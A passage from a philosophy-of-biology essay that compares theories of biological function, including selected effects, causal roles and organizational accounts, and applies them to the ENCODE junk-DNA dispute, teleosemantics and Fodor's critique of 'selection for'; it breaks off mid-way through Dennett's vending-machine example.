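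However, some undesigned processes are products of selection. When an antibody meets the foreign substance that it fits, the immune system makes many more antibodies like it. This is a selection process within the body, and natural selection presumably favored animals that had it because it protected them from disease. The process can therefore have a function, just as a heart can. The brain's learning mechanisms also evolved, so they may have functions even though evolution has none.

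Harriet Fagerberg objects that if selection within a lifetime can create functions, those functions may conflict with evolved ones. For example, an antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and an acquired function of attacking the body's own healthy tissue. Garson accepts this and compares it to a person holding two conflicting beliefs. Garson also points out that the traditional theory allows conflicts, because natural selection can favor a trait in individuals while working against it in groups. But if Garson is right, we can know that something is performing one of its functions without knowing whether it is working as it should overall.

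### The accidental double

If scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of you, philosophers would usually call it Swampman, after a similar story by Donald Davidson. Its heart would pump just as yours does, but that heart wouldn't be a copy of an earlier one, and it wouldn't exist because earlier hearts pumped. Millikan accepts that pumping therefore wouldn't be the heart's function. In her view, the double's eyes wouldn't be for seeing, and its scratching would have no purpose even when it itched.

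Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a person has ever appeared without a history of selection, so complex and useful organs are excellent evidence of functions. But they are only evidence, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence of acidity and not acidity itself.

This is a reasonable defense of a theoretical definition, but the definition has an awkward consequence. Millikan says that none of the double's parts could be defective. Suppose one of its heart valves becomes blocked and the double collapses. A doctor would treat it like any other patient, and would surely think something had gone wrong with its heart. A selected-effect theorist can agree that the blockage is bad for the double, but not that its heart is failing to do what it should.

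The double's children would be less of a problem. Their hearts would be copies of one that pumped, and would exist partly because that heart pumped. On Millikan's rough definition, their hearts would therefore be for pumping, although their parent's identical heart was not for anything.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon mention a more realistic version of the problem. Suppose the first striped zebra got its stripes from a new mutation. The stripes kept flies away, but no earlier stripes had done so, so on Millikan's account they had no function. Millikan can't reply that such things never happen, because new mutations occur all the time. She could say that the first stripes were a lucky accident and that stripes acquired a function only in later generations. That is a fair description of how the trait began, but it also means that we couldn't tell by examining the zebras whether their stripes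 had a function.

### Does the function explain the trait?

Supporters of the selected-effect theory often defend it by saying that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. Christie and colleagues think this is true only when natural selection works in an unusually simple way.

If flies always prefer plain coats, striped zebras get fewer bites and have more offspring, so stripes spread. "Stripes are for deterring flies" is then a good summary of what happened. But suppose that flies evolve to specialize in whichever pattern is most common. Stripes help at first because most animals are plain. If stripes become common, the flies adapt and start to prefer them. In this imaginary case, stripes spread because they were rare, yet under the theory their function is still to reduce bites, with no mention of rarity. Christie and colleagues raise the same problem for other kinds of frequency-dependent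 selection, in which a trait's advantage depends on how common it is.

They also discuss *bet-hedging*, in which organisms accept a lower average return in exchange for fewer disasters. In their example, good and bad years are equally likely, and the numbers are relative reproductive outputs.

| | Good year | Bad year | Average | After one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary type | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
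| Cautious type | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.504 |

The cautious type does worse on average, but it gradually takes over because reproductive success multiplies from year to year. The explanation depends on what happens in both good and bad years, yet Christie and colleagues argue that a selected-effect function reflects only the occasions when a trait did better than its rivals, which here are the bad years.

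Defenders of the theory have a good answer to this example, which is to consider the function of the strategy as a whole. That function is to keep a lineage going when the weather is unpredictable, so the relevant conditions are the variation between years, not just the bad years. The same answer works for plants whose seeds sprout in different years, so that a single drought can't kill all of them.

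Another reply is that Christie and colleagues have changed the question. They ask why a trait has a certain frequency in a population, whereas Millikan and Neander were asking why an individual has it. Peppered moths, for example, can be light or dark. Birds have more trouble seeing light moths on clean tree trunks and dark moths on sooty ones. A light moth alive today is light partly because its ancestors' color once hid them from birds, even if there were also sooty periods when being light was dangerous. On this view, both colors have the function of camouflage, even though only one can perform it in a given forest.

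But not every selected-effect theorist can give this reply. Garson doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes, and thinks it explains only why stripes occur in the population. Anyone who agrees with him needs a different answer to Christie and colleagues.

The remaining option is to say that a trait's function is only part of the explanation for why the trait exists, as causes usually are. This seems right, but it weakens the case for the theory. Christie and colleagues point out that rival theories can also cite facts that help explain why a trait exists. They add that the noise of the heart has helped doctors with stethoscopes save many lives. If any contribution to survival is enough to give a trait a function, perhaps making noise is a function of the heart.

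That doesn't quite follow, because selection needs variation. Noses hold up glasses, but this has never given people with noses an advantage over people without them. Similarly, there have been no people with silent hearts whose illnesses doctors could miss. But hearts do vary in how easy they are to hear, and if some of that variation is inherited, it may have slightly affected who survived.

John Matthewson has raised a more general version of this problem. Selection can be strong or weak, but we usually think that a trait either has a function or doesn't. Hairs in the nostrils keep out dust, so selection has probably favored them. It has much more strongly favored the channels that carry chloride through cell membranes, since people whose channels don't work have cystic fibrosis. Matthewson sees no principled place to draw a line, and suggests that functions come in degrees too. The alternative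 is to say that any amount of selection gives a trait a function, and that we ignore most of these functions because they are unimportant. This keeps functions independent of our interests, but makes it much harder to be sure that a given effect isn't a function.

The theory has most trouble with signals, which matter to philosophers who want to explain meaning in terms of function. Giving a truthful alarm call has no benefit if no one responds, and responding has no benefit if the calls are unreliable. Senders and receivers evolve together, so what each gains keeps changing. Christie and colleagues think the theory works best when one side stays the same while the other adapts. Their example, which is an odd model for communication in general, is an orchid that looks and smells like a female wasp and so tricks male wasps into trying to mate with it.

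### Selection as a filter

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object instead that natural selection is only a passive filter. Hearts pump, animals find food, and cells repair themselves, and selection lets some of the results through to the next generation. They conclude that functions must come from the work organisms do, and that the selected-effect theory leads to a regress. If your heart gets its function from your ancestors' hearts, and theirs got it from earlier ones, it is hard to see how hearts ever acquired one.

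The regress is less serious than it looks, because Millikan's definition requires earlier hearts to have pumped but doesn't require pumping to have been their function already. The first simple hearts could have pumped by luck. In this theory, the useful work of earlier hearts explains why there are hearts now, which doesn't imply that selection does the pumping.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon's objection that the theory ignores present benefit is stronger. Under the theory, a new and useful trait has no function, while an inherited one may keep its function for some time after it has become harmful. They would instead define functions by the work an organism does now to keep itself from breaking down. If selection is a passive filter, there is even less reason to think it has an objective.

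Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, objects to an "externalist" interpretation of the theory, on which the environment shapes organisms through natural selection and what goes on inside them does nothing to direct adaptation. Rama argues that this view can't fully explain why traits persist, because each generation has to develop them again. Some traits may also exist because an organism with that kind of body couldn't develop or survive without them, which would make them neither accidents nor things that selection favored.

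A selected-effect theorist can accept most of this. The pumping of earlier hearts can help to explain present hearts even if embryonic development is also part of the explanation. The theory also doesn't require every trait without a function to be an accident. A structural feature that selection never favored has no selected-effect function, regardless of why it exists.

Rama's own proposal is harder to reconcile with the usual theory. Rama suggests that traits get their functions from the way organisms regulate their interactions with their surroundings, and that selection favors the traits because of those functions. Rama acknowledges that the idea is still a sketch, but if it is correct, the first heart that helped an animal stay alive had a function before selection could favor it.

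## Can something have a function without a history of selection?

On the selected-effect theory, the first heart to pump blood had no function, because it had no pumping ancestors. Other theories define a part's function by what it does now. On those theories, the first heart can have a function, and natural selection, or some other process that selection didn't produce, might have one too.

### Functions as contributions to a system

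Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the idea that a thing's function explains why it is there. Suppose a stone falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, and people living nearby use its shadow to tell the time. Showing the time is now the stone's function, but the stone is there because the building collapsed. An ordinary sundial's function explains its presence only because somebody made the sundial to serve that function. A heart's function can't explain its presence in this way, because nobody made hearts.

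Cummins doesn't think natural selection fills this gap. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small pump that removes excess water. Some marine species have one too, almost certainly for the same reason, although they have the opposite problem. Each organism has the pump because it inherited genes for it, whatever the pump does. Selection can remove some of the variants that mutation produces, but it can't change an organism's genes. So Cummins thinks it is wrong to call selection negative feedback if this means that success or failure alters what organisms inherit. This argument is less of a problem for theorists like Garson, who think selection explains only why a trait occurs in a population.

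According to Cummins, functions explain how a system does something. An assembly line can build cars because one worker fits the doors, another fits the wheels, and so on in a certain order. Fitting doors is a worker's function because we need to mention it to explain how the line builds cars. The worker may also whistle, but whistling isn't a function because it plays no part in the explanation.

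To find functions of this kind, we choose something that a system can do, divide it into simpler things that its parts can do, and show how these combine. More exactly, x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an explanation of how s can do G, if:

- x can do F in s; and
- the explanation is adequate and relies partly on x's ability to do F.

If x is the heart and s is the circulatory system, F is pumping and G is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. Philosophers now call functions of this kind *causal-role functions*.

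The heart's thumping is a harder case. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds form a throbbing noise whose tempo depends on how fast the heart beats. This correctly explains the noise, partly by something the heart can do, but Cummins replies that the explanation is hardly worth giving. Such an explanation is more valuable if the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and if the parts work together in a complex way. The throbbing is just many smaller noises added together, so its explanation does badly on all three criteria. These criteria are matters of degree, and Cummins accepts that there is no sharp line between functions and other effects.

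### Functions in anatomy

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, argue that anatomists need causal-role functions. Suppose a fish crushes snails with its jaws. If one strong muscle forces two bones together, there is little to analyze. But the jaws may roll and grind in a way that no single muscle could produce. A weak muscle might then have the function of moving a bone into position in time to support the next part of the movement. An anatomist can work this out without knowing how the jaw evolved. Finding that the fish also makes mating sounds with its jaws would not change how the muscle contributes to crushing.

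The history of selection is often much harder to discover. In 1985, Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested models of insects and found that very short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped an insect warm up. Selection may therefore have favored wings for warmth first and for flight only later, but it is practically impossible to tell when the change happened. Most ancient structures can't be tested even in this way.

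It can also be hard to tell which trait selection favored. If insects that stay in the air longer find more mates, average flight time may increase over the generations. Wing area, muscle chemistry, body size and leg length may change along with it, partly because the same genes affect many traits. We would know that selection favored longer flight, but not which of these traits had longer flight as its function.

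These difficulties don't refute the selected-effect theory, because a thing can have a function that nobody can discover. But they suggest that anatomists who speak confidently about what a muscle is for usually aren't referring to past selection.

Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan have replied that causal-role functions can't account for defective organs. A badly deformed heart can't pump, so pumping isn't its causal-role function, and they think we need its history of selection to classify it as a heart. Amundson and Lauder answer that anatomists identify organs by their structure, position and embryonic origin. Even a useless heart has distinctive muscle tissue that an anatomist could recognize under a microscope. This is a good account of what makes it a heart, but it doesn't explain why it *should* pump.

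### Choosing what to explain

On Cummins's account, clouds seem to have the function of making rain if we want to explain the water cycle. Amundson and Lauder dismiss examples like this because analyzing the water cycle this way would have little value by Cummins's own criteria, and scientists don't bother to do it.

Tumors are harder to dismiss. Many release chemicals that make nearby blood vessels branch towards them, and the new vessels bring the oxygen the tumors need to keep growing. In an explanation of how tumors grow, these chemicals have the function of attracting blood vessels. This is a good analysis by Cummins's criteria, because the steps are simpler than growth itself, differ from it in kind, and depend on a complex organization. Yet nobody would say something has gone wrong with the patient if a tumor fails to attract a blood supply.

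Causal-role functions therefore pass the explanation test but not the failure test. The heart contributes to circulation regardless of what we think, but we choose to explain circulation rather than something else, and that choice doesn't make circulation the intended result.

Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, argues that causal-role theorists can account for malfunction by saying, roughly, that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A heart that can't pump is then defective because other hearts can. But by the same reasoning, a tumor that can't attract blood vessels is defective because other tumors can. The comparison shows what is normal for a type of system, but we still need a reason to care whether such systems do what they normally do.

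### Contributions to an organism's goals

An organism's own goals might give its parts functions without a history of selection. In the 1970s, Christopher Boorse proposed that a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the goal-directed system that contains it. An account of functions then depends on an account of goal-directedness, which has its own difficulties. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, add that goal-directedness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have parts with functions.

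Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini defend a newer version, which Piccinini developed with Corey Maley. It starts from four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping other organisms. A function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to one of these goals. Neurons transmit signals and give off heat, but Dong and Piccinini regard the heat as a by-product. If a headache sends you to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys your office, it has saved your life, but that isn't a function of headaches because they don't regularly protect people from bombs. If your digestion slows down while you are running, your gut isn't malfunctioning, because your muscles need the blood more urgently.

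On this view, a gene that enables a bacterium to resist an antibiotic has that function as soon as the bacterium acquires it. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi think, in *Selection is Inescapable*, that the selected-effect theory can assign functions to most new traits, since they are usually small changes to old ones and inherit the old function. For example, when a patch of light-sensitive cells first folded inward, its function was still to detect light, even though it could now also detect the light's direction.

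Their more serious objection is about epidemics. Suppose pneumonia became so widespread that most people's lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen. Lungs would then no longer regularly contribute to survival, so it seems that supplying oxygen would no longer be their function. But we want to say that these lungs are failing to do what they should.

Dong and Piccinini reply in *Rethinking Functions* that we should consider only the occasions when lungs do contribute to survival, which they do by supplying oxygen. Similarly, sperm rarely fertilize an egg, but when they contribute to reproduction, they almost always do so by fertilizing one. They also suggest that a contribution is regular enough to be a function if natural selection *could* act on it, whether or not it has.

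In a comment on their reply, Hundertmark asks whether any actual trait has to make the contribution. If not, a womb has the function of releasing eggs, because it would be useful if wombs did that. But if some lungs must be supplying oxygen now, a severe enough epidemic would still deprive all lungs of their function. The obvious solution, which seems right, is to require only that lungs supplied oxygen at some time in the past. A lung's function then depends on history again, though not necessarily on a history of selection.

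It is also unclear why these four goals set the standard. Dong and Piccinini say that populations must pursue them to continue existing. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that populations are supposed to continue existing.

### Parts that maintain what maintains them

Organizational accounts try to derive the standard from the way living things keep themselves going. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2009 that a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organization that maintains the part. The heart, for example, circulates blood to the lungs and gut, which supply it with oxygen and food. An organism needs a constant supply of energy to avoid falling apart, so a heart that stops pumping undermines what keeps it in existence. García-Valdecasas and Deacon similarly propose to define functions by the work an organism does now.

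These accounts exclude the marble, which stays at the bottom of the bowl without doing anything. A candle flame comes closer to qualifying, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Mossio and colleagues exclude the flame too, since it doesn't produce distinct parts that make different contributions.

Reproduction is a bigger problem. Cummins points out that in some species, including certain salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the animal. These organs clearly have a function, but it can't be to maintain the salmon. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in 2011 that parents and offspring belong to one self-maintaining organization that outlasts any individual. Sex organs help maintain this organization, which produces sex organs in the next generation.

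The reply works only if we have a good reason to treat a series of separate bodies as one system. It also brings the organizational account closer to the selected-effect theory, which says that today's salmon have sex organs because those of earlier salmon worked. The main difference is that the organizational account doesn't require salmon with these organs to have outcompeted salmon without them.

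### How much of the human genome has a function?

The meaning of "function" became a public dispute in 2012, when the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) reported that it could assign a "biochemical function" to about 80% of human DNA. ENCODE is an international project that began in 2003 to identify all the functional parts of the human genome. According to *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014), the media widely reported that ENCODE had disproved the existence of large amounts of "junk" in the genome.

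The figure came from 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types. According to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, the key finding was that most of the genome takes part in at least one biochemical event in at least one cell type. For example, a cell may copy a stretch of DNA into RNA, or a gene-regulating protein may attach to the DNA.

Critics said this standard was far too easy to meet. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) argues that, by the same reasoning, when a car hits a pedestrian, the hood has the function of harming the pedestrian and the pedestrian has the function of denting the hood.

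Dan Graur and colleagues preferred to look for signs of selection. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, a process called *purifying selection*, so DNA in which mutations are harmful changes less over evolutionary time than DNA in which they make no difference. Science News' *Reports of junk DNA's 'demise' were based on junky logic* quotes Graur's team saying that most studies of this kind find less than 15% of the genome to be functional. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range of 3–15%.

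*Is junk DNA bunk?* (Doolittle, 2013) asks what ENCODE's methods would find in much larger genomes. Lungfish have about 30 times as much DNA as we do. If they had about the same number of functional elements as us, most of their DNA would be junk or have only a structural role. If they had 30 times as many, we would have to explain why an animal that seems no more complex than us needs them. *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) mentions that lungfish might spread the same work over far more DNA, which would make them extremely inefficient. The other explanation is that ENCODE's methods would be counting things that aren't functions.

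The answer to "how much of the genome is functional?" therefore depends on the definition.

| What makes a stretch of DNA functional | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| It has some physical or chemical effect | All of it |
| It takes part in a biochemical event that ENCODE measured | About 80% |
| It contributes to a capacity of the cell or organism | Depends on the capacity |
| Purifying selection acts on it | 3–15% |

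The 80% and 3–15% figures can both be correct, since they measure different things. In 2014, some of ENCODE's scientists defended the project by saying that both causal-role and selected-effect functions matter in molecular biology. That is reasonable, but 80% isn't really an estimate of causal-role functions either. Cummins's definition requires a contribution to something the larger system can do, and a cell may copy DNA into RNA by accident and never use the RNA. To show that a stretch of DNA has a causal role, biologists could delete it and see what the cell or organism can no longer do. Davini (2022), in *Function Pluralism in Biology*, notes that this is a common way to attribute functions, and that Doolittle accuses ENCODE of inferring them merely from the existence of an activity.

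ENCODE's later definition of function is closer to Cummins's. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) counts a biochemical activity as functional only if it has a role in regulating genes or the genome. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in human DNA that "may serve functional roles".

Mattick and Dinger (2013) argue in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* that the lower figure, 3–15%, relies on a circular assumption. Researchers judge whether a sequence has changed unusually slowly by comparing it with DNA they assume has no function, such as the remains of sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. If some of that DNA does have a function, the test will miss other functional DNA as well. Mattick and Dinger add that regulatory DNA can change a good deal and still work.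 These objections are reasons to treat the estimate as uncertain, but they don't show that biochemical activity is evidence of selection.

### More than one kind of function

Most philosophers of biology now accept more than one notion of function as legitimate, and many think each branch of biology mainly uses one of them. Amundson and Lauder, for instance, associate selected effects with the study of animal behavior and causal roles with anatomy.

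Garson argues in *How to be a function pluralist* that neuroscience needs selected effects as well, because the generalized selected-effect theory also covers selection within a lifetime. If a kitten is blind in one eye from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex soon respond only to the other eye, because active connections from the good eye displace inactive ones from the blind eye. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, since kittens that grow up in darkness keep the normal proportion of neurons that respond to both eyes. On the generalized theory, the connections that survive this selection have the function of transmitting visual information.

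Physiology may need a similar notion. No two hearts are exactly alike, so physiologists describe a normal heart instead of analyzing each one. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that this idea of normal function isn't the one Cummins defined. Neander thinks selection is a good way to make sense of it, but supporters of goal-contribution accounts would disagree.

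Garson instead looks at the question a biologist is asking. Tim Caro studied zebra stripes to find out why zebras have them, and Garson thinks selected effects answer that kind of question. Kathleen Prudic studied the eyespots on butterfly wings to find out how they help butterflies survive now, which they do by drawing attacks away from vital organs. Garson thinks causal roles answer this second kind of question, and that both kinds come up in every branch of biology.

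### Can a whole process have a function?

Natural selection could have a causal-role function only as part of a larger system. Cummins thinks this is why we don't usually speak of the function of a whole organism, unless we are explaining something like a hive or an ecosystem. An ecologist might explain how a forest recovers from a new disease partly by the spread of resistant trees. Selection would then have the function of spreading resistance. But another might explain how the forest's pests overcome pesticides, and selection would have a function there too. Neither explanation shows that selection is *supposed* to do these things.

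On a goal-contribution account, selection has a function only if it regularly contributes to the goals of some organism or group of organisms. Individual organisms aren't promising candidates, because selection works partly through some of them dying young or failing to breed. Groups might be better candidates, but selection can also favor individuals at the expense of their group.

On an organizational account, to have a function, selection would have to help maintain something that in turn maintains selection. It may do this, because it depends on reliable inheritance and tends to remove organisms that are bad at copying their DNA. But its function would then be to keep inheritance reliable, which is not what people usually mean when they say that evolution aims at spreading genes.

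Reward learning is a much better candidate on all three accounts because it takes place inside an animal. It helps explain how the animal finds food, it regularly contributes to survival, and it helps feed the animal, which in turn keeps the brain alive. This gives the learning process a function without making the reward signal its objective. If an animal did nothing but press a lever that excited its dopamine neurons, it would get plenty of the signal, but its learning would no longer be helping it survive.

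## Does past selection settle which objective a thing has?

A salmon can aim at a stream that has dried up if a state in its brain still represents that stream. But that state might represent only the stream's smell, and then the smell would be the salmon's goal. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories on which what an inner state represents depends on its function. Most of its supporters take functions to be selected effects, meaning the effects for which past selection favored a trait. If they are right, past selection determines what the salmon's brain state represents, and so what the salmon is aiming at.

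### From function to content

Philosophers call what a state represents its *content*. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a problem. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has caused this kind of belief, the theory implies that the belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. The same would go for every other mistake, so nobody could have a false belief.

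Functions help explain misrepresentation because things don't always do what they are for. A state whose function is to occur when a cat is present can still occur when there is only a fox, just as a heart can fail to pump. The state then misrepresents the fox as a cat.

A history of selection may leave a thing's function unclear. Fred Dretske gives the example of an ocean bacterium that lives where there is little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into the mud, away from the oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium will follow it upwards and die. This looks like a failure if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen. But perhaps their function is only to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Selection favored bacteria that avoided oxygen *by* following the field, so the history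 seems to support both descriptions.

### What the frog's inner state means

The best-known example in this debate is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things in its pond are flies, and flies are good to eat. When something small and dark moves past, the frog's visual system produces a signal that makes its tongue shoot out. The signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". We can't find out which by watching the frog, because it would snap at the same things whichever the signal meant.

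Millikan's answer depends on what uses the signal. In her theory, one system produces a representation and another consumes it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means danger. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue. That mechanism helped ancestral frogs when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "food here, now".

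Neander objected that catching a fly helped a frog only if the fly wasn't infected and no crow was standing nearby. The frog's signal would then seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing a signal with that meaning, because nothing that reaches its eyes carries information about infections or crows. A fly's shape and movement do carry information about food, since most things that look like that are edible.

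Neander's own theory ties the signal's meaning more closely to what the detector responds to. Frogs' eyes have never responded to how nutritious something is, so selection can't have favored them for doing so. It favored them for responding to small, dark, moving things, and that is what the signal means. The eyes also respond to the light a fly reflects, but as a means of responding to the fly, so the signal isn't about the light. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented anything. Frogs can still make mistakes, though. Those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

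David Papineau starts with desires instead. A desire's content is the effect for which selection favored it, and a belief's content is, roughly, whatever would guarantee that acting on the belief satisfies the desire. If you want food and a belief leads you to look in the fridge, the belief is that there is food there. Frogs may not have beliefs and desires, and Papineau used to think that their inner states therefore had no definite content. In 2016 he proposed a broader theory, closer to Millikan's, that also covers simpler animals.

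Nicholas Agar combines Millikan's and Neander's answers, and Manolo Martínez thinks the signal refers to the natural kind that explains why small, dark, moving things are so often food. The table shows what each view implies if the frog snaps at a small, dark pellet or at an edible beetle that looks like a fly.

| View | What the signal means | Pellet | Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Mistake | Correct |
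| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Mistake | Correct |
| Martínez | Something like "fly" | Mistake | Mistake |
| Papineau's earlier view | Nothing definite | No clear answer | No clear answer |

These philosophers could agree on every detail of how frogs evolved and still disagree about the signal, because they disagree about which part of that history matters. Choosing between their views requires something other than the history.

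Paul Pietroski offered the story of the *kimu* as an objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary animals that are all color-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. In Millikan's theory, the inner state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", and adds that the kimu would happily run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

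Millikan accepts the result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills just to see the sunrise. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, and she argues that it also fits the science of vision better, since on the standard theories animals represent how things look before they represent anything deeper about them. Millikan's theory is more useful for explaining why the behavior was worth having. If both kinds of explanation are legitimate, there may be no single right answer about the frog. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has yet found a convincing solution.

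### Selection of and selection for

Part of the problem is that "selection favored it" can mean two things. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains the difference with a toy he first described in 1984. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, along with several disks whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When you shake it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls stop in the middle and the green balls reach the bottom.

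In a population, there is selection *of* a trait if individuals with the trait do better on average, and selection *for* it if the trait causes them to do better. If only small balls can fall through a set of holes to the bottom, and the small balls are also the green ones, then counting the bottom as winning means there is selection of both small balls and green balls. But there is selection only for being small, because the balls get through as a result of their size. Similarly, there was selection of hearts that make a thumping noise, but the selection was for pumping, because pumping is what helped the animals that had them.

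Size and color always go together in this toy, but we can still separate their effects, because a large green ball would get stuck. Biologists can similarly separate the effects of genes that always occur together by disabling one at a time and checking which affects survival and reproduction.

This doesn't work so well for the frog. In 1990, the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a pond where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog that could recognize flies as flies would catch exactly as many flies as one that snapped at moving specks, so selection couldn't favor either frog over the other. A real frog's eyes respond to specks, but specks were worth catching only because they were food, and food was easy to catch because it looked like a speck. Both properties mattered to the frog's success, whereas color makes no difference in the toy.

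Effects that follow from one another raise the same problem. In Neander's example, some antelopes have an altered form of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better feeding makes them more resistant to disease and better at escaping predators, and they have more young. Selection favored the new hemoglobin for *all* of these effects, because each led to the next. If the high pastures had been bare, the extra oxygen wouldn't have brought the same benefit. Sober's distinction rules out side effects, such as a slight change in the color of the blood, but it doesn't determine which of the useful effects is the hemoglobin's objective.

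The toy's mechanism also doesn't determine what counts as winning. We could just as well have said that staying at the top counts as winning, and then there would be selection for being large. Sober agrees that this is up to us, but thinks natural selection is different because there the winning traits are always those that enhance survival and reproduction. That is true, but it only reflects what biologists mean by natural selection, and it doesn't imply that anything is trying to win.

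### Fodor's objection

Fodor later challenged even the distinction between pumping and thumping. In *Against Darwinism*, he imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The ones that sell best also have elaborate roots. She is selecting for market value and not for roots, because she wants money and would choose zinnias with short roots if those sold best. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor asks what could make it true that it selects for one of two traits that always occur together.

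Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). In Sober's reconstruction, it goes roughly like this:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, there must be facts about what would have happened if some hearts had done only one of these things.
2. Such facts require either a mind that does the selecting or laws about which traits selection favors.
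3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So it is false that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

The fourth step rests on the fact that a trait's usefulness depends on almost everything else. Being small helps some animals and harms others, so there is no law that smaller animals outcompete larger ones. Fodor compares evolutionary explanations to the claim that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because of the mud, which may be true even though there are no laws about mud and battles.

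The most common reply is that selection for a trait just means that the trait causes reproductive success, and causation doesn't require a mind. In a review quoted by Cobb (2010), Okasha writes that the difference between a trait that is selected for and one that merely accompanies it is "just the ordinary distinction between causality and correlation". Because of how bodies work, animals would have survived if their hearts had pumped silently, but died if their hearts had thumped without pumping.

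Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that they never denied this. They agree that there is a fact about which trait causes success, and that scientists can discover it by experiment. They argue that natural selection can't discover it, because it can't run experiments or look inside an animal. But selection doesn't need to discover it, just as the toy sorts balls by size without measuring them. Fodor had conceded in the earlier paper that the toy's structure determines what it selects for. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, reasonably asks why the same can't be true of mechanisms in nature.

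Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that the reply makes the theory of natural selection empty. Peter Godfrey-Smith had written in the London Review of Books that a trait is being selected for if it is causing increased reproductive success. They respond that we then can't explain why a trait was selected for by saying that it caused success, just as we can't explain why John is a bachelor by saying that he is an unmarried man. That is correct, but biologists mainly want to explain why a trait is common *now*. The fact that it caused success in earlier generations can explain this, even if "selected for" is just another way of stating that fact.

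Sober also thinks there are laws of selection, although biologists call them models. One comes from Ronald Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose a generation has 80 males and 20 females, who mate at random and have 100 offspring between them. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 1.25 offspring each and the females average 5. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who have daughters will have more grandchildren. So there is selection for producing daughters whenever males are in the majority, in any species.

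We can know that selection favored pumping without having a general theory of selection. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt that such a theory could be built from cases like this one, because a law of selection would have to cover countless kinds of creatures and environments, whereas the law of gravity involves only masses and distances. They may be right that there is little to say about what all selected traits have in common.

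Fodor also connects selection with minds because there can be selection for one trait and not another that occurs with it, just as you can intend to buy small balls without intending to buy green ones, even if all the small balls are green. It may therefore seem that selection must involve something like an intention. Sober points out that ordinary causal claims also depend on such distinctions. A ball falls through a hole because it is small and not because it is green, and nobody thinks this requires a mind. So "selection favored sharp eyes for finding food" doesn't imply that anything intended the eyes to find food.

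So the objection fails against evolutionary biology. It is stronger against teleosemantics, because the fly's appearance and its nutritional value both helped cause the frog's success. Neither is a side effect, so we can't choose between them by replying that "selection for" is a causal notion.

### The vending machine

Perhaps there is nothing more to find out. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine that accepts US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. It also enters Q when someone inserts a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which looks different but has the same weight, size and material. In the United States, that counts as a mistake.

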